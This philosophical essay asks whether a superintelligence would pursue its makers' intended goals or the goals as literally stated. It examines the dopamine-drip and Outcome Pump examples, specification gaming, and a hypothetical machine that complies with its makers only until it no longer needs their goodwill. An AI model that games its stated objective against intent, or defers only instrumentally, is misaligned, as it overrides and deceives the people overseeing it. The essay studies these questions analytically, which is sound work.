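# Whether a rational superintelligence would read its goals as they were meant

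## What it means for a machine to have a goal, and to be told one

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have long disagreed about what a very capable machine would do with a badly worded objective. Some expect it to pursue the objective literally, whatever the damage. Others reply that a machine clever enough to do such damage would also be clever enough to see what its makers had wanted, and would act on that. Their reply depends on the *correctness argument*, according to which a self-improving rational agent aims above all to act correctly and so interprets its goal in the sense most probably intended. Both camps use the words "goal", "rational" and "interpret", and a fair part of their disagreement arises because they mean different things by them.

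Both sides of the debate use the same story. Programmers who want people to be happy build a powerful machine and give it the goal of making people happy. The machine works out how pleasure arises in the brain, compares the ways of producing it, and connects every human being to a drip of dopamine, a chemical messenger that popular accounts equate with pleasure. The plan works extremely well by the measure the programmers gave the machine, but none of them would have approved it.

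The psychologist Gary Marcus sketched this scenario in the *New Yorker* in 2012. Richard Loosemore gave it a nickname and attacked it in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make humanity happy by such means, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it makes the same proposal. A longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, describes the machine as having good intentions, which its programming carried out in an unexpected way. This description assumes that the machine's intention is separate from its programming and that the mistake lies in the programming. Much of the dispute between the camps is about whether the two can differ.

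### Ends, means and numbers

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because doing so serves a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) remarks that filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for many people, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. In the drip story, happiness is the final goal and the drips are instrumental. If the machine learned that the drip makes people miserable after a week, it would stop using the drip, which mattered only as a means to happiness. Learning which means work could not make it give up the goal of happiness in the same way, because it does not pursue happiness as a means to anything else.

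*Instrumental rationality* is skill at choosing effective means to whatever final goals one has. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking, who would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol, believing that it holds gin. Her choice fits her beliefs and her desire, but it will go badly because she lacks information. A superhumanly well-informed machine would make few mistakes of that sort. People who find the drip story absurd often seem to have such mistakes in mind, but the machine in the story is not wrong about what a drip does.

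Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this same skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A *superintelligence* is a system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the relevant part for his purposes is its instrumental reasoning, which far exceeds any human's. Much of the literature supposes that people will write only a *seed AI*, a much weaker first version that repeatedly improves its own code. Its programmers have to settle its goal before any superintelligence exists that they could consult about the wording. If they give the seed a mistaken account of happiness, every later version at least starts out from that mistake.

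Theorists usually describe the goal of such an agent with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent can seldom be sure where a plan will lead, so it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. That total is the plan's *expected utility*. Say the rule counts happy people, in billions. A programme of better medicine and shorter working hours has an even chance of making 6 billion or 4 billion people happy, while the drip has a 90 per cent chance of making 8 billion happy and a 10 per cent chance of failing altogether. With these invented figures the comparison runs:

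(0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 4) = 5, against (0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 0) = 7.2

The machine chooses the drip. A cleverer machine would estimate the probabilities better and compare more plans, but it would still choose by the same sum, which has no term for what the programmers intended.

### Three ways for a machine to have a goal

A machine's goal can be code that ranks outcomes, a disposition produced by training, or a sentence the machine reads. Interpreting the goal means something different in each case, and when the goal is code, the machine may not interpret it at all.

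The arithmetic above applies to a goal written in code. Loosemore describes a class of imagined designs that follow this pattern, with explicit goal statements, machinery that breaks them into subgoals, and an expected utility function over states of the world. It is an easy mistake to picture a mind inside such a machine that reads the code and decides how to interpret it. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) repeats anecdotes from programming tutors that show how natural this mistake is. Students wrote comments in their Pascal programs (notes for human readers, which the computer skips) telling the machine what to display. One of them asked how else the computer would understand what he wanted. Another student's program printed a total before calculating it, and he thought the computer should put the lines in the right order, since that order was only logical.

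Yudkowsky answers that no such reader exists: "The program is the AI." A commenter under the essay defended the last student, because in a functional programming language the computer could work out the order by itself. That is true, but it supports Yudkowsky's point more than the student's, because somebody had to build that ability into the language.

A machine with this kind of goal uses the goal in its computations and never has to interpret it. Kaj Sotala, discussing his draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, compared this to hunger. People get hungry without first asking what purpose hunger evolved to serve, and they don't stop being hungry if a meal would not serve that purpose. Loosemore objects that engineers could easily add a routine that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers now say they intended. They could, and a machine with that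 routine might behave much better, but it would consult its makers because they had written code for consulting them, not because it was rational.

Most current systems get their tendencies through training. Engineers feed a program examples, or score what it does, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until the results are good. Nobody writes down the resulting goal. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, described AI on the podcast Clearer Thinking as "grown, not crafted", and compared the process to the evolution of human tastes. An observer of early humans would have seen them eating more or less what they needed. Their enthusiasm for honeycomb might have hinted at a sweet tooth, but the gap between what people liked and what was good for them became obvious only when they were clever enough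 to create more options.

Yudkowsky's example, which Loosemore quotes, is a neural network that learns to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If a superintelligence used the network's classifications to define its goal, tiny molecular smiley faces might satisfy that goal as well as happy people do, because nothing in the training pictures ruled them out. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could hardly fail to tell a smiley from a human face. He seems right about what the machine would know, but the trained network that supplies its goal might still treat the two as the same, because knowledge elsewhere in the machine does not retrain the network.

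For a machine of this kind, interpreting its goal would have to mean something like examining its own tendencies and forming a view of what they add up to. It could also study the history of its training to work out what its trainers wanted. These inquiries can give different answers, much as a person can learn both that she craves sugar and what the craving once did for her ancestors. Loosemore is more hopeful about designs without explicit goal code. When a system's values emerge from many weak constraints acting on one another, he expects context to count for a great deal and no single faulty line to wreck the whole, and he cites some seven billion human beings as examples. He may well be right that such systems are less brittle, but the design does not settle which values they would end up with.

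A machine can also be given a goal as a sentence. In the discussion of Sotala's draft, a critic, Alexander Kruel, asked him to imagine a machine whose utility function consisted solely of the English sentence "Make people happy." Kruel asked why the machine would not work out what we meant and act accordingly. This is interpretation in the ordinary sense, because the sentence has an author, its words leave a lot open, and the machine needs some view of what the author meant before it can do much. Human listeners constantly use *charitable interpretation*, which means reading an instruction in the sense its author most probably intended. Some people who work on safety would prefer machines to have goals of roughly this sort. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for systems that follow instructions in safe ways, rather than systems that optimise extremely hard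 for long-term aims of their own.

A sentence cannot be the whole of a goal. English words stored in a machine do nothing until code or a trained disposition connects them with action. That code or disposition might lead the machine to do what the speaker most likely meant, to make the literal words come true, or to produce whatever earned a high score in training. All three kinds of machine could understand "Make people happy" equally well, so Kruel's question is about what connects the words with action.

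### What was wished for and what was wanted

A machine's *stated goal* is the objective people give it, whether in code, a reward or words. Its *intended goal* is what those people wanted the objective to achieve. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump.

The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. To the user, the outcome simply happens, by some physically possible route. The user can also assign each outcome a probability of triggering a reset. If the pump resets 99 per cent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent of the time when it lands tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Yudkowsky calls such an assignment a future function, and it plays much the same role as a utility function.

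A fire has trapped a man's mother in a building. He uses a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, but he has an Outcome Pump in his pocket. The pump does not take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph, lets its scanners pick out her body, and sets the future function to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body far from the centre. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which raises the reset probability to nearly 1 in any future where someone presses it. As the man reaches for the button, a burning beam drops on him. Although the button looks like a safeguard, it in effect makes the pump favour any future in which nobody presses it, including those in which the user is dead.

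He could try again with a rule against explosions, and then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. He wanted her to live, but he wished for her to be farther from the building. He also wanted her not to be burned or terrified, and he wanted the family dog to survive, though not if saving it meant her death. Each patch adds one more of his judgments, and Yudkowsky thinks the man would have to keep adding them until he had written down everything he values: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The story supports that claim only for a device that can choose among very many ways to grant a wish. Yudkowsky sets aside genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, and a weak pump given a crude wish might do no harm. Satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats the intended one is now called *specification gaming*.

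In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky says the story is about how complex human values are, and is not, as some readers have thought, a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand them. He points out that the pump is not an AI, and that the complexity of human values bears on what one would need to get a superintelligence to *want*, not on what it could understand. Because the pump understands nothing, the story involves no misunderstanding, yet the stated goal still differs from the intended one. For the same reason, the story cannot show that a machine that did understand would behave as the pump does.

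Suppose a superintelligent machine has the stated goal as its final goal and knows that its makers intended something else. It may have instrumental reasons to do what they intended for a time, for example if they would otherwise switch it off, but those reasons come from its circumstances and lapse once it no longer needs their goodwill. If its makers built in a preference for what they meant, its reason to follow their intent comes from that design. What the machine has reason to do also depends on the theory of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war, knows which button will do it, and intends to press it. His attitudes are coherent. Theories that ground reasons in an agent's desires imply that he ought to press the button, while theories that ground them in what is independently valuable presumably imply that this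 is false.

Defenders of the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, expect the machine to reason coherently and still keep the goal it has, even if it isn't the intended one. According to the correctness argument, the machine's rationality would lead it to prefer the intended goal. Does rationality alone give it a reason to do so, if it faces no threat of being switched off and has no built-in deference?

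## The argument that a rational machine wants to be correct

Alexander Kruel made the plainest case that a rational superintelligence would read its goals as they were meant. He made it around 2012, posting as XiXiDu, in a handful of comments on Kaj Sotala's draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. The draft responds to a published dialogue between Luke Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Sotala refers to his employer in the draft as SI, short for the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in early 2013.

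Goertzel had complained that warnings about AI relied on minds picked at random from all possible minds, which nobody was proposing to build. He was thinking of a roughly human-like machine with a benevolent-looking goal, raised with care. Sotala tried to show that even this machine would very probably turn out badly. He argued that it would be safe only if the concepts in its goal were close enough to ours, and that a machine that shared most of our concepts but had a different concept of time might still destroy humanity. Kruel asked how close the concepts had to be, and why a machine that could outthink us about everything else would fail to get that close.

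It is hard to tell how far Kruel believed his own objections. He introduced them as points that "certain people" might raise, said he was writing "in critique mode" to help Sotala improve the draft, and later offered to play someone who was slow to understand. But he also stated his main premise as his own opinion. Sotala found the first comment useful enough to ask other readers to vote it up.

### Five steps

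Kruel never numbered his premises. Put in order, with the conclusion last, they come to this:

1. The most basic drive of any highly capable agent is the drive to act correctly.
2. An agent without that drive would never have become superhumanly intelligent.
3. An agent that reflects on itself and improves itself has to interpret its own workings and remove any vagueness it finds there.
4. The correct reading of a vague goal is the one its authors most probably intended.
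5. So the agent acts on the intended goal, even where the stated goal would permit something else.

Kruel supports premise 1 in two separate ways. In one comment he says that the drive to act intelligently and make correct decisions must be basic "by definition". If the premise is true only by definition, it can't reassure anyone, because a machine that doesn't count as intelligent in Kruel's sense could still put the human race on dopamine drips.

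Premise 2 is the better support, because it concerns how such a machine could come about. Kruel gives it one sentence, but there is a good reason to accept it. A seed AI becomes a superintelligence by rewriting itself many times, and any rewrite might break something. Suppose a careless machine has a 1 per cent chance of ruining itself at each rewrite. Its chance of surviving 500 rewrites is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. A machine that checks its work and cuts the risk to 0.01 per cent has about a 95 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but any superintelligence that arose in this way would almost certainly have come from the careful kind, whether or not anyone had set out to make it careful. However, it would have been careful about whether the new code works, and a machine devoted to drips could pass that test as well as any other.

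Premise 3 came out of a disagreement with Sotala, who had said that a machine does not interpret its programming, because the machine is its programming. Kruel asked whether Sotala was describing a "behavior executor", a program that runs fixed routines without considering what they are for. Such a program might make a good tool, but it would hardly redesign itself into something superhuman. To redesign itself, a machine has to examine its own routines and form some view of what they do.

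The argument is probably strongest where a machine has to reinterpret its goal. A seed AI might start with code that measures happiness by counting smiles in camera images. If a later generation replaces the cameras with instruments that track single molecules, the old code no longer works on the new data, and the machine has to decide what its goal means, however intelligent it is. It could reconstruct the images the old cameras would have taken and keep counting smiles in them, or it could ask what the counting was for, as Kruel's argument requires.

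Premise 4 is meant to make it do so. Kruel says that if the machine wants to pursue its goal in the most correct sense, it will have no particular preference for the most literal one. Another commenter under the draft described the method as trying several interpretations and picking the one that makes the most sense. Applied to "Make people happy", this method would rank the drip near the bottom, since hardly anyone who says those words means anything like that, and a superintelligence would know this better than we do.

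The conclusion also assumes that the drive in premise 1 outweighs everything else in the machine, including the stated goal as it currently operates. Kruel supplies this assumption almost in passing. People have many attachments that would stop them from adopting someone else's goals, and Sotala had mentioned his own. Kruel answers that the machine has no such attachments, including any built-in aversion to revising its goals to suit another agent, and that it mostly wants to be correct. He doesn't explain why a machine that people built to pursue happiness would care less about happiness than about being correct.

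### Maps, a quiz machine and God's law

Kruel uses examples from existing technology to answer Sotala's claim that a machine needs concepts like ours. He points out that Google Maps picks destinations that fit what we intend, even though none of us carries a detailed digital map of the world in our heads. It directs someone who asks for McDonald's to the restaurant, not to the home of a Mr McDonald. IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answered questions correctly without even a shallow grasp of the concepts in them. His third example is speech recognition. If crude programs can do what we mean with so little understanding, it seems unreasonable to expect a superintelligence to do worse.

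One commenter in the thread disputes the facts. They say that Google Maps sometimes goes wrong in highly inconvenient ways and that a human travel agent would do much better. They add that many of Watson's answers were bizarre and that a member of the US Congress had beaten it. These complaints have become a weaker defence of Sotala over time, since they only point out that the technology of the day was not yet very good.

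A stronger reply is that Google Maps does what its users intend because its engineers wanted it to, tested it on what users wanted, and corrected it when it failed. The program didn't work out the users' wishes and decide to honour them because it was rational. The example shows that people can build a machine that serves the intended goal within a narrow task, which is encouraging, but it doesn't support the idea that the machine's own intelligence would make it serve that goal if the engineers had aimed it at something slightly different. A third commenter said Kruel seemed to be picturing a machine programmed to ask for human help in working out its goals. On that reading, Kruel is predicting what engineers will build. The commenter thought developers might well build such a machine, and that Sotala's draft had said too little about it.

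In his remaining example, about motives, Kruel asks whether Sotala's comparison with hunger is right, and suggests that the machine is closer to a person trying to follow God's law.

The comparison shows what Kruel has in mind better than his premises do. A believer has a text full of commands, some of them vague. He thinks that their author's intention settles what they require, and that he should find out what it is. If he discovered that he had been following the letter of a command in a way that defeated its purpose, he would be dismayed and would change his conduct. He wouldn't feel that somebody else's goal had replaced his own, because his goal all along was to do what God meant, and the text was his evidence of that.

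But this is true of believers because they want to obey. A historian of religion may understand the same commands better than most of the faithful and still not keep the fasts, without making any error of scholarship or logic. If a machine wants to do its makers' will as the believer wants to do God's, it will read its instructions in the way Kruel describes. Kruel would say that this desire comes from the drive to be correct, but the historian also has a strong drive to be correct, and it doesn't make her want to obey.

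### The machine too dull to be dangerous

An older argument, often presented alongside Kruel's, supports a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. According to this argument, a machine too unintelligent to understand what its makers meant would also be too unintelligent to do much harm.

Hibbard made an early version of this argument in 2006, in his reply to Yudkowsky about the molecular smileys. He accused Yudkowsky of imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face. Loosemore, who reprints part of the exchange, calls Hibbard's reaction quite reasonable.

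Yudkowsky returned to the example in 2011 with a point that is hard for Hibbard to answer. If the training somehow excluded every smiley and every microscopic doll, so that only real smiling human faces counted, the machine would turn the available matter into as many of those faces as it could. The result would be no better, even though the machine could tell a face from a picture of one as well as Hibbard can.

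Loosemore made an earlier version of the argument in an article that preceded his 2014 paper, and called the opposing view the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". He argued that a machine that couldn't distinguish giving people pleasure from putting them all on a drip would be just as confused about other matters, such as whether to run a million amps through its own circuits or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy, and so would never have become powerful. He later complained that his critics had focused on the wrong point, and said his real subject was a machine whose plans flatly contradict its own description of its goal, but the cruder argument has persisted.

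Loosemore's opponents partly invited this argument. In the 2014 paper he quotes a list of questions and answers in which Muehlhauser imagines a superintelligence "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to look after a utopia for them. Loosemore sees a glaring inconsistency between being unstoppably intelligent and believing that benevolence might involve such a thing. He is right if the machine's goal really is benevolence, as Muehlhauser's description says. But a machine whose goal is a quantity that its designers mistook for benevolence need not hold any foolish belief about benevolence.

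In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the AI researcher Bundy (2016) makes a related but more modest argument. He holds that any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these machines endanger individual people but not humanity. This usefully corrects the idea that dumb machines are harmless, but it assumes that a threat to humanity would also have to come from dumb machines, which is the point in dispute.

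The older argument is a dilemma. If the machine doesn't understand what its makers meant, it isn't intelligent enough to threaten the world. If it does understand, it will do what they meant. The first claim is plausible for a fully grown superintelligence, but less so for a seed AI, which may be good at programming and poor at understanding people, and which acquires its goal at that stage. Nothing in the argument supports the second claim. Hibbard and Loosemore argue at length that the machine would understand, but they seem to have found the claim that it would then act accordingly too obvious to need defending.

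Critics of this argument mostly accept that the machine would understand what people meant. A reply to Loosemore headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* points out that Yudkowsky expects the machine to hear the protests and correctly conclude that people hate the plan. He expects it to continue with the drips anyway, but not because it is certain that it is right. Sotala's draft makes the same point in one of its first premises: whether the machine comes to understand what we wanted is irrelevant unless that understanding guides its actions "in the right way".

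Kruel's argument matters because it is an attempt to fill this gap. Parts of his comments only repeat the older argument, as when he complains of a "discontinuity" between the machine's superior intelligence and its inability to tell which information is relevant to its goal. But he also asks why the machine would care to act in a way that does not reflect our true intentions, and he offers the drive to be correct as a reason it would not. This is a claim about motivation and, if true, would connect understanding with action. His question is slightly loaded, because the machine could act against our intentions without any wish to thwart us, simply by caring about something else in which they had no place.

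### Two recent relatives

*ASI motives and the ontonormative goods (re IABIED's core argument)*, which Zsolt Tanko posted in May 2026, is a recent argument of this kind. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have motives alien to ours. Tanko thinks any superintelligence would come to value the true, the beautiful and the good. It would value truth because it must perceive the world accurately for its actions to serve its purposes, and beauty because elegant theories tend to be simpler and apply more widely. Since it has to keep itself going, some things are good for it and others bad, and Tanko believes a concept of goodness grows out of this and comes to shape everything it does.

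The case for truth is close to Kruel's premise 2 and about as strong. The case for goodness is much weaker, because something can be good for the machine and terrible for everyone else. One reader asked how these values differed from the aims that almost any agent would find useful, and suggested that the machine might see more beauty in spirals than in human beings. Tanko was willing to describe his values as the core of those useful aims. He also says explicitly that he is not predicting outcomes, and that a superintelligence that shared our deepest values might still treat us badly. He therefore keeps something like Kruel's drive to be correct but drops the conclusion Kruel drew from it, which seems the better of the two to drop.

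*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It accepts that a superintelligence with any goal is logically possible, but argues that one developed from language models would carry the deep structure of human values, and that complex systems tend to settle into cooperation. The machine's good behaviour would then depend partly on what it was developed from, so someone could accept this argument and still think Kruel was wrong about rational agents in general.

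### Where the objections fall

Kruel's critics dispute different steps of his argument. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis dispute premise 2, or what Kruel infers from it. They accept that a superintelligence must be very good at getting things right, but reply that it could value correctness purely as a means, as a burglar values an accurate floor plan. Correctness would then be an instrumental goal, and could not override the final goal it serves.

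Sotala's reply challenges premise 3 and the assumption that the machine has no attachment to its present goal. A machine may study its own workings closely and still judge every proposed change by the goal it has now. Another objection to premise 3 comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. A machine that finds its goal vague can give some weight to each of several readings and act without first settling on one. A defender of premise 4 would then have to explain why the makers' intention should decide the weights.

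Loosemore's 2014 paper supports Kruel's position, but it starts from the machine's knowledge that its own reasoning can go wrong, so it does not depend on premise 1. Engineers who want to build respect for the intended meaning into the goal can accept the conclusion for the machines they build, but they base it on the design and would not expect it to hold for a machine without that design.

The most far-reaching objection is that the word "correct" changes meaning partway through the argument, so the conclusion does not follow. In premise 2, a mistake is a false belief or broken code, and a machine that made many of those could not improve itself much. In premise 4, a mistake is a failure to do what somebody else wanted. A machine could go through 500 rewrites without making the first kind of mistake and still make the second kind every day.

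## Three things "correct" can mean, and which of them rationality requires

A belief is correct if it is true, and a plan is correct if it is an effective way to reach its goal. An action taken on someone's instruction is correct if it is faithful to what that person intended. People switch between these uses without noticing because in ordinary work they mostly coincide. A pharmacist who fills a prescription correctly knows what the drug does, measures it accurately, and gives the patient what the doctor intended. A pharmacist who wanted to poison the patient would need the same knowledge and skill, but would not be faithful to the doctor's intention.

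Kruel's argument moves from accuracy and effectiveness to faithfulness using premise 4, that the correct reading of a vague goal is the one its authors most probably intended. The premise is plainly true if the question is what the authors meant. What a doctor meant by a scrawled line is a fact, so a belief about it can be true or false, and a superintelligence would presumably get such facts right. But a machine deciding what to do is answering a different question, unless its goal already makes the two questions the same.

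The usual vocabulary of AI research makes these meanings easy to confuse. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook, on building agents that "do the right thing". In the model they describe, people give the machine an objective, and the right thing is whatever best achieves it. The paper objects that real objectives are never complete. For example, telling a self-driving car to avoid collisions doesn't settle what it should do if avoiding one means hitting a building. When an objective has a gap or a mistake in it, a machine can do something that is right by the textbook's standard but that its makers would consider wrong.

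### The drip against a flourishing society

Suppose a machine can either put everyone on the dopamine drip or build a flourishing society, in which people are healthy and free and mostly glad to be alive. It has studied its makers closely and is 99 per cent sure that by "happy" they meant flourishing. It leaves a 1 per cent chance that they meant measured pleasure. The scores are invented:

| Plan | Measured pleasure | Flourishing |
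|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drip | 100 | 0 |
| Flourishing society | 60 | 100 |

If the machine's goal is to maximise measured pleasure, it compares 100 with 60 and picks the drip. The 99 per cent doesn't affect that comparison. Even if the machine became completely certain that the drip would horrify the programmers, the scores would still be 100 and 60.

Now give a machine with exactly the same beliefs the goal of doing what the programmers meant. It has to allow for both things they might have meant:

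Flourishing society: (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × 60) = 99.6

Dopamine drip: (0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 100) = 1

This machine picks the flourishing society by a wide margin. It would switch to the drip only if its confidence that the programmers meant flourishing fell below two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. Evidence about the programmers can therefore change this machine's plan, but not the pleasure maximiser's.

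It is hard to find the mistake that Kruel would say the pleasure maximiser has made. It knows what the drip does and what the programmers meant, and it has chosen the option that best achieves its goal. Its only failing is that it has not done what they wanted. Counting that as a failure of rationality assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

Improving the machine could make the outcome worse. Suppose an early version wrongly believes that the brain soon adapts to the drip. It gives the drip only 50 for measured pleasure, so it builds the flourishing society. A later version knows more neuroscience, corrects the figure to 100 and puts people on the drip instead. Its beliefs are more accurate and its plan is more effective, but its score on what the makers wanted has dropped from 100 to 0.

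Kruel could reply that a machine's makers would give it the goal of happiness, not measured pleasure, and that a machine that equates happiness with an instrument reading has a false belief, which a superintelligence would correct. This is a good reply for a machine whose goal really refers to happiness, but not for one whose code just adds up instrument readings. And a machine that did pursue happiness would be guided by the truth about happiness rather than by its makers' intention, and the two could differ if the makers had odd ideas about happiness.

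A separate drive to be correct would also make very little difference to what a machine like the pleasure maximiser does. According to *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), fully specifying an agent's goals in a given environment also settles its actions, except when several are tied for best, because one can work out which actions are best. The paper adds that simple models of this kind can misdescribe people, who have competing goals and unstated constraints. A machine with similar goals and constraints might have more reason to ask what purpose its goals were meant to serve.

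### The map and the utility function

In a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, Rob Bensinger answered the claim that a superintelligence could not misunderstand us. His narrator asks a superintelligent genie to fulfill his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The narrator concludes that this disaster is impossible, because the genie can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody had built it to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood him and did not care.

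Bensinger accepts that a superintelligence's map of the world could include what we value, probably in more detail than we could supply. But the machine's utility function need not refer to that part of the map. In the drip example, the 99 per cent is part of the map, while the utility function determines which scores the machine tries to raise.

Bensinger also explains why self-improvement would favour some kinds of correctness over others, which bears directly on premise 2. Greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so almost any machine that can improve itself has a reason to become more accurate and effective, but caring about human values is useful for hardly any goal. A machine can also discover its factual mistakes without much help from us, since a false prediction fails and broken code crashes. Bensinger thinks it is much harder to set up a process that rewards a machine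 for better and better answers to ethical dilemmas. People can score a machine's conduct and train it on the results, but any faithfulness it acquired that way would come from the people doing the scoring, and Kruel's argument was supposed to show that the machine would become faithful by itself.

Bensinger points out that telling a seed AI to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to find them doesn't avoid the problem, because programmers have to write that instruction in code too, with the same imperfect understanding that made them want help in the first place. He allows that a programmer who could make the machine care about its makers' true intentions would have solved the problem, but the solution would come from the programmer's design.

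The distinction between map and utility function is clearest for a machine with explicit goal code. In a trained network, what the system knows and what motivates it may depend on the same connections, and nobody can point to a separate utility function. For such a system, Bensinger has to claim that its knowledge could improve while its motives stayed the same. That seems likely enough, but it depends on how networks learn, and the distinction alone cannot establish it. Bensinger also treats a machine with nearly the right values as about as bad as one with the wrong ones. This is more doubtful, but his reply to the correctness argument doesn't depend on it.

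Bostrom gave much the same answer in *Superintelligence* (2014), in his discussion of *perverse instantiation*. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines this as a machine satisfying its goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions, so the term describes the same behavior as specification gaming. In one of Bostrom's cases, people ask a machine to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles. In another, they ask it to make them happy, and it reduces them to an endlessly repeated digital recording of a drugged mental episode. Bostrom imagines someone objecting that a superintelligence must know we didn't mean that. He replies that it may well know, but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers intended.

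Critics could reasonably object to his wording that a looped recording isn't happy, or isn't us, and so wouldn't achieve a final goal of making us happy. It would be safer to say that the machine's final goal is whatever its code represents as happiness. The reply then holds without assuming that the machine is stupid. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, points out that this type of failure presupposes a great deal of success, because somebody must first have built an agent of unprecedented competence.

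Bostrom's reply is about the finished superintelligence. It doesn't address how well an earlier version might have understood happiness when its goal was formed. Someone who thinks machines can acquire a good concept of happiness early on may hope to build the goal from that concept. Whether that would work is an engineering question, and engineers would still have to connect the concept to the goal.

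### A built-in aim of agency

Premise 1 is the claim that a capable agent's most basic drive is to act correctly. Several philosophers have defended something like it more carefully than Kruel did. *Constitutivism* is the view that anything that acts is thereby committed to certain standards, because being guided by them is part of what makes it an agent. If constitutivists are right, a superintelligent agent would be subject to those standards whatever its programmers wrote.

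Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, explains the idea with chess. Someone who moves the pieces legally but makes no effort to achieve checkmate, or at least a draw, is not really playing. Checkmate is a *constitutive aim* of chess, meaning that every instance of playing has that aim and that having it is part of what makes the activity chess. Katsafanas adds a principle, which he calls Success, that an aim sets a standard for whatever has it and so gives rise to reasons. If moving the rook brings checkmate closer, the player has a reason to move it. Constitutivists hope to find an aim like this in action as such, which is much harder because robbing a shop, taking a nap and brushing one's teeth don't obviously have any aim in common.

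David Velleman thinks the common aim is self-understanding. He starts by observing that people usually know what they are intentionally doing without checking. A man walking to his office doesn't need to watch his feet to find out where he is going. Velleman explains this by saying that agents want to know what they are doing, and satisfy this desire by forming expectations about what they will do and then fulfilling them. Katsafanas gives the example of wanting a cup of coffee. If he poured himself a cup, he would understand what he was doing, but if he poured the whole pot down the sink, he wouldn't. On Velleman's theory, the desire to know what one is doing lies behind every action, so every agent has some reason to act in ways it can understand.

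Christine Korsgaard makes the bolder claim that anything that acts is already committed to a central principle of morality. For her, something counts as an action only if it comes from the agent as a unified whole, rather than from just one of its impulses. Self-conscious agents can step back from their desires, so they need a principle for choosing among them, and some principles unify the agent better than others. Korsgaard argues that only Kant's *categorical imperative*, which tells us to act on principles we could will everyone to follow, unifies an agent completely.

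Either theory would give premise 1 some content, but Kruel's argument also requires the drive to be correct to outweigh everything else. Katsafanas's chess player may see a checkmate in two moves and pass it up to prolong an enjoyable game. She is still playing chess, though another aim temporarily outweighs her constitutive one. Similarly, a machine might be unable to act without some concern for correctness and still choose its actions on the basis of measured pleasure.

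The best-known objection to constitutivism, from Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006), is that the standards of agency matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent. Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) illustrates this with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should get out of the building. The standards of chess matter to her only if she has some reason to be playing. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, a being very similar to an agent but without the built-in aim. When a constitutivist tells it that it can't count as an agent without that aim, it answers that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent".

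Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that we can't step outside agency as we can a game, because every other activity falls under it, including asking whether to be an agent. A shmagent that demands reasons is already doing what agents do, so its claim to be indifferent undermines itself. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, grants that agency may be inescapable for us, but denies that we should do something merely because we can't avoid doing it.

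Silverstein thinks agency is easy to escape, since people do it whenever they fall asleep, and he defends constitutivism on other grounds. He argues that only a being that can act for reasons has any reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reason a non-agent has to become an agent, just as it makes no sense to ask what reason a sleeper has to wake up. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, goes further and argues that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent at all. An object can be red because of how its surface reflects light, without another red thing to explain its redness. Facts about agency might give rise to reasons in the same way, with no earlier reason to explain them.

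These replies may well save constitutivism as an account of what agents have reason to do, but they are much less useful for predicting what a machine will do. Ferrero grants that a being can be utterly indifferent to agency, and argues only that it could not defend its position in a rational discussion without taking part in agency itself. That argument doesn't apply to a machine that is connecting people to drips, because the machine isn't trying to defend a position.

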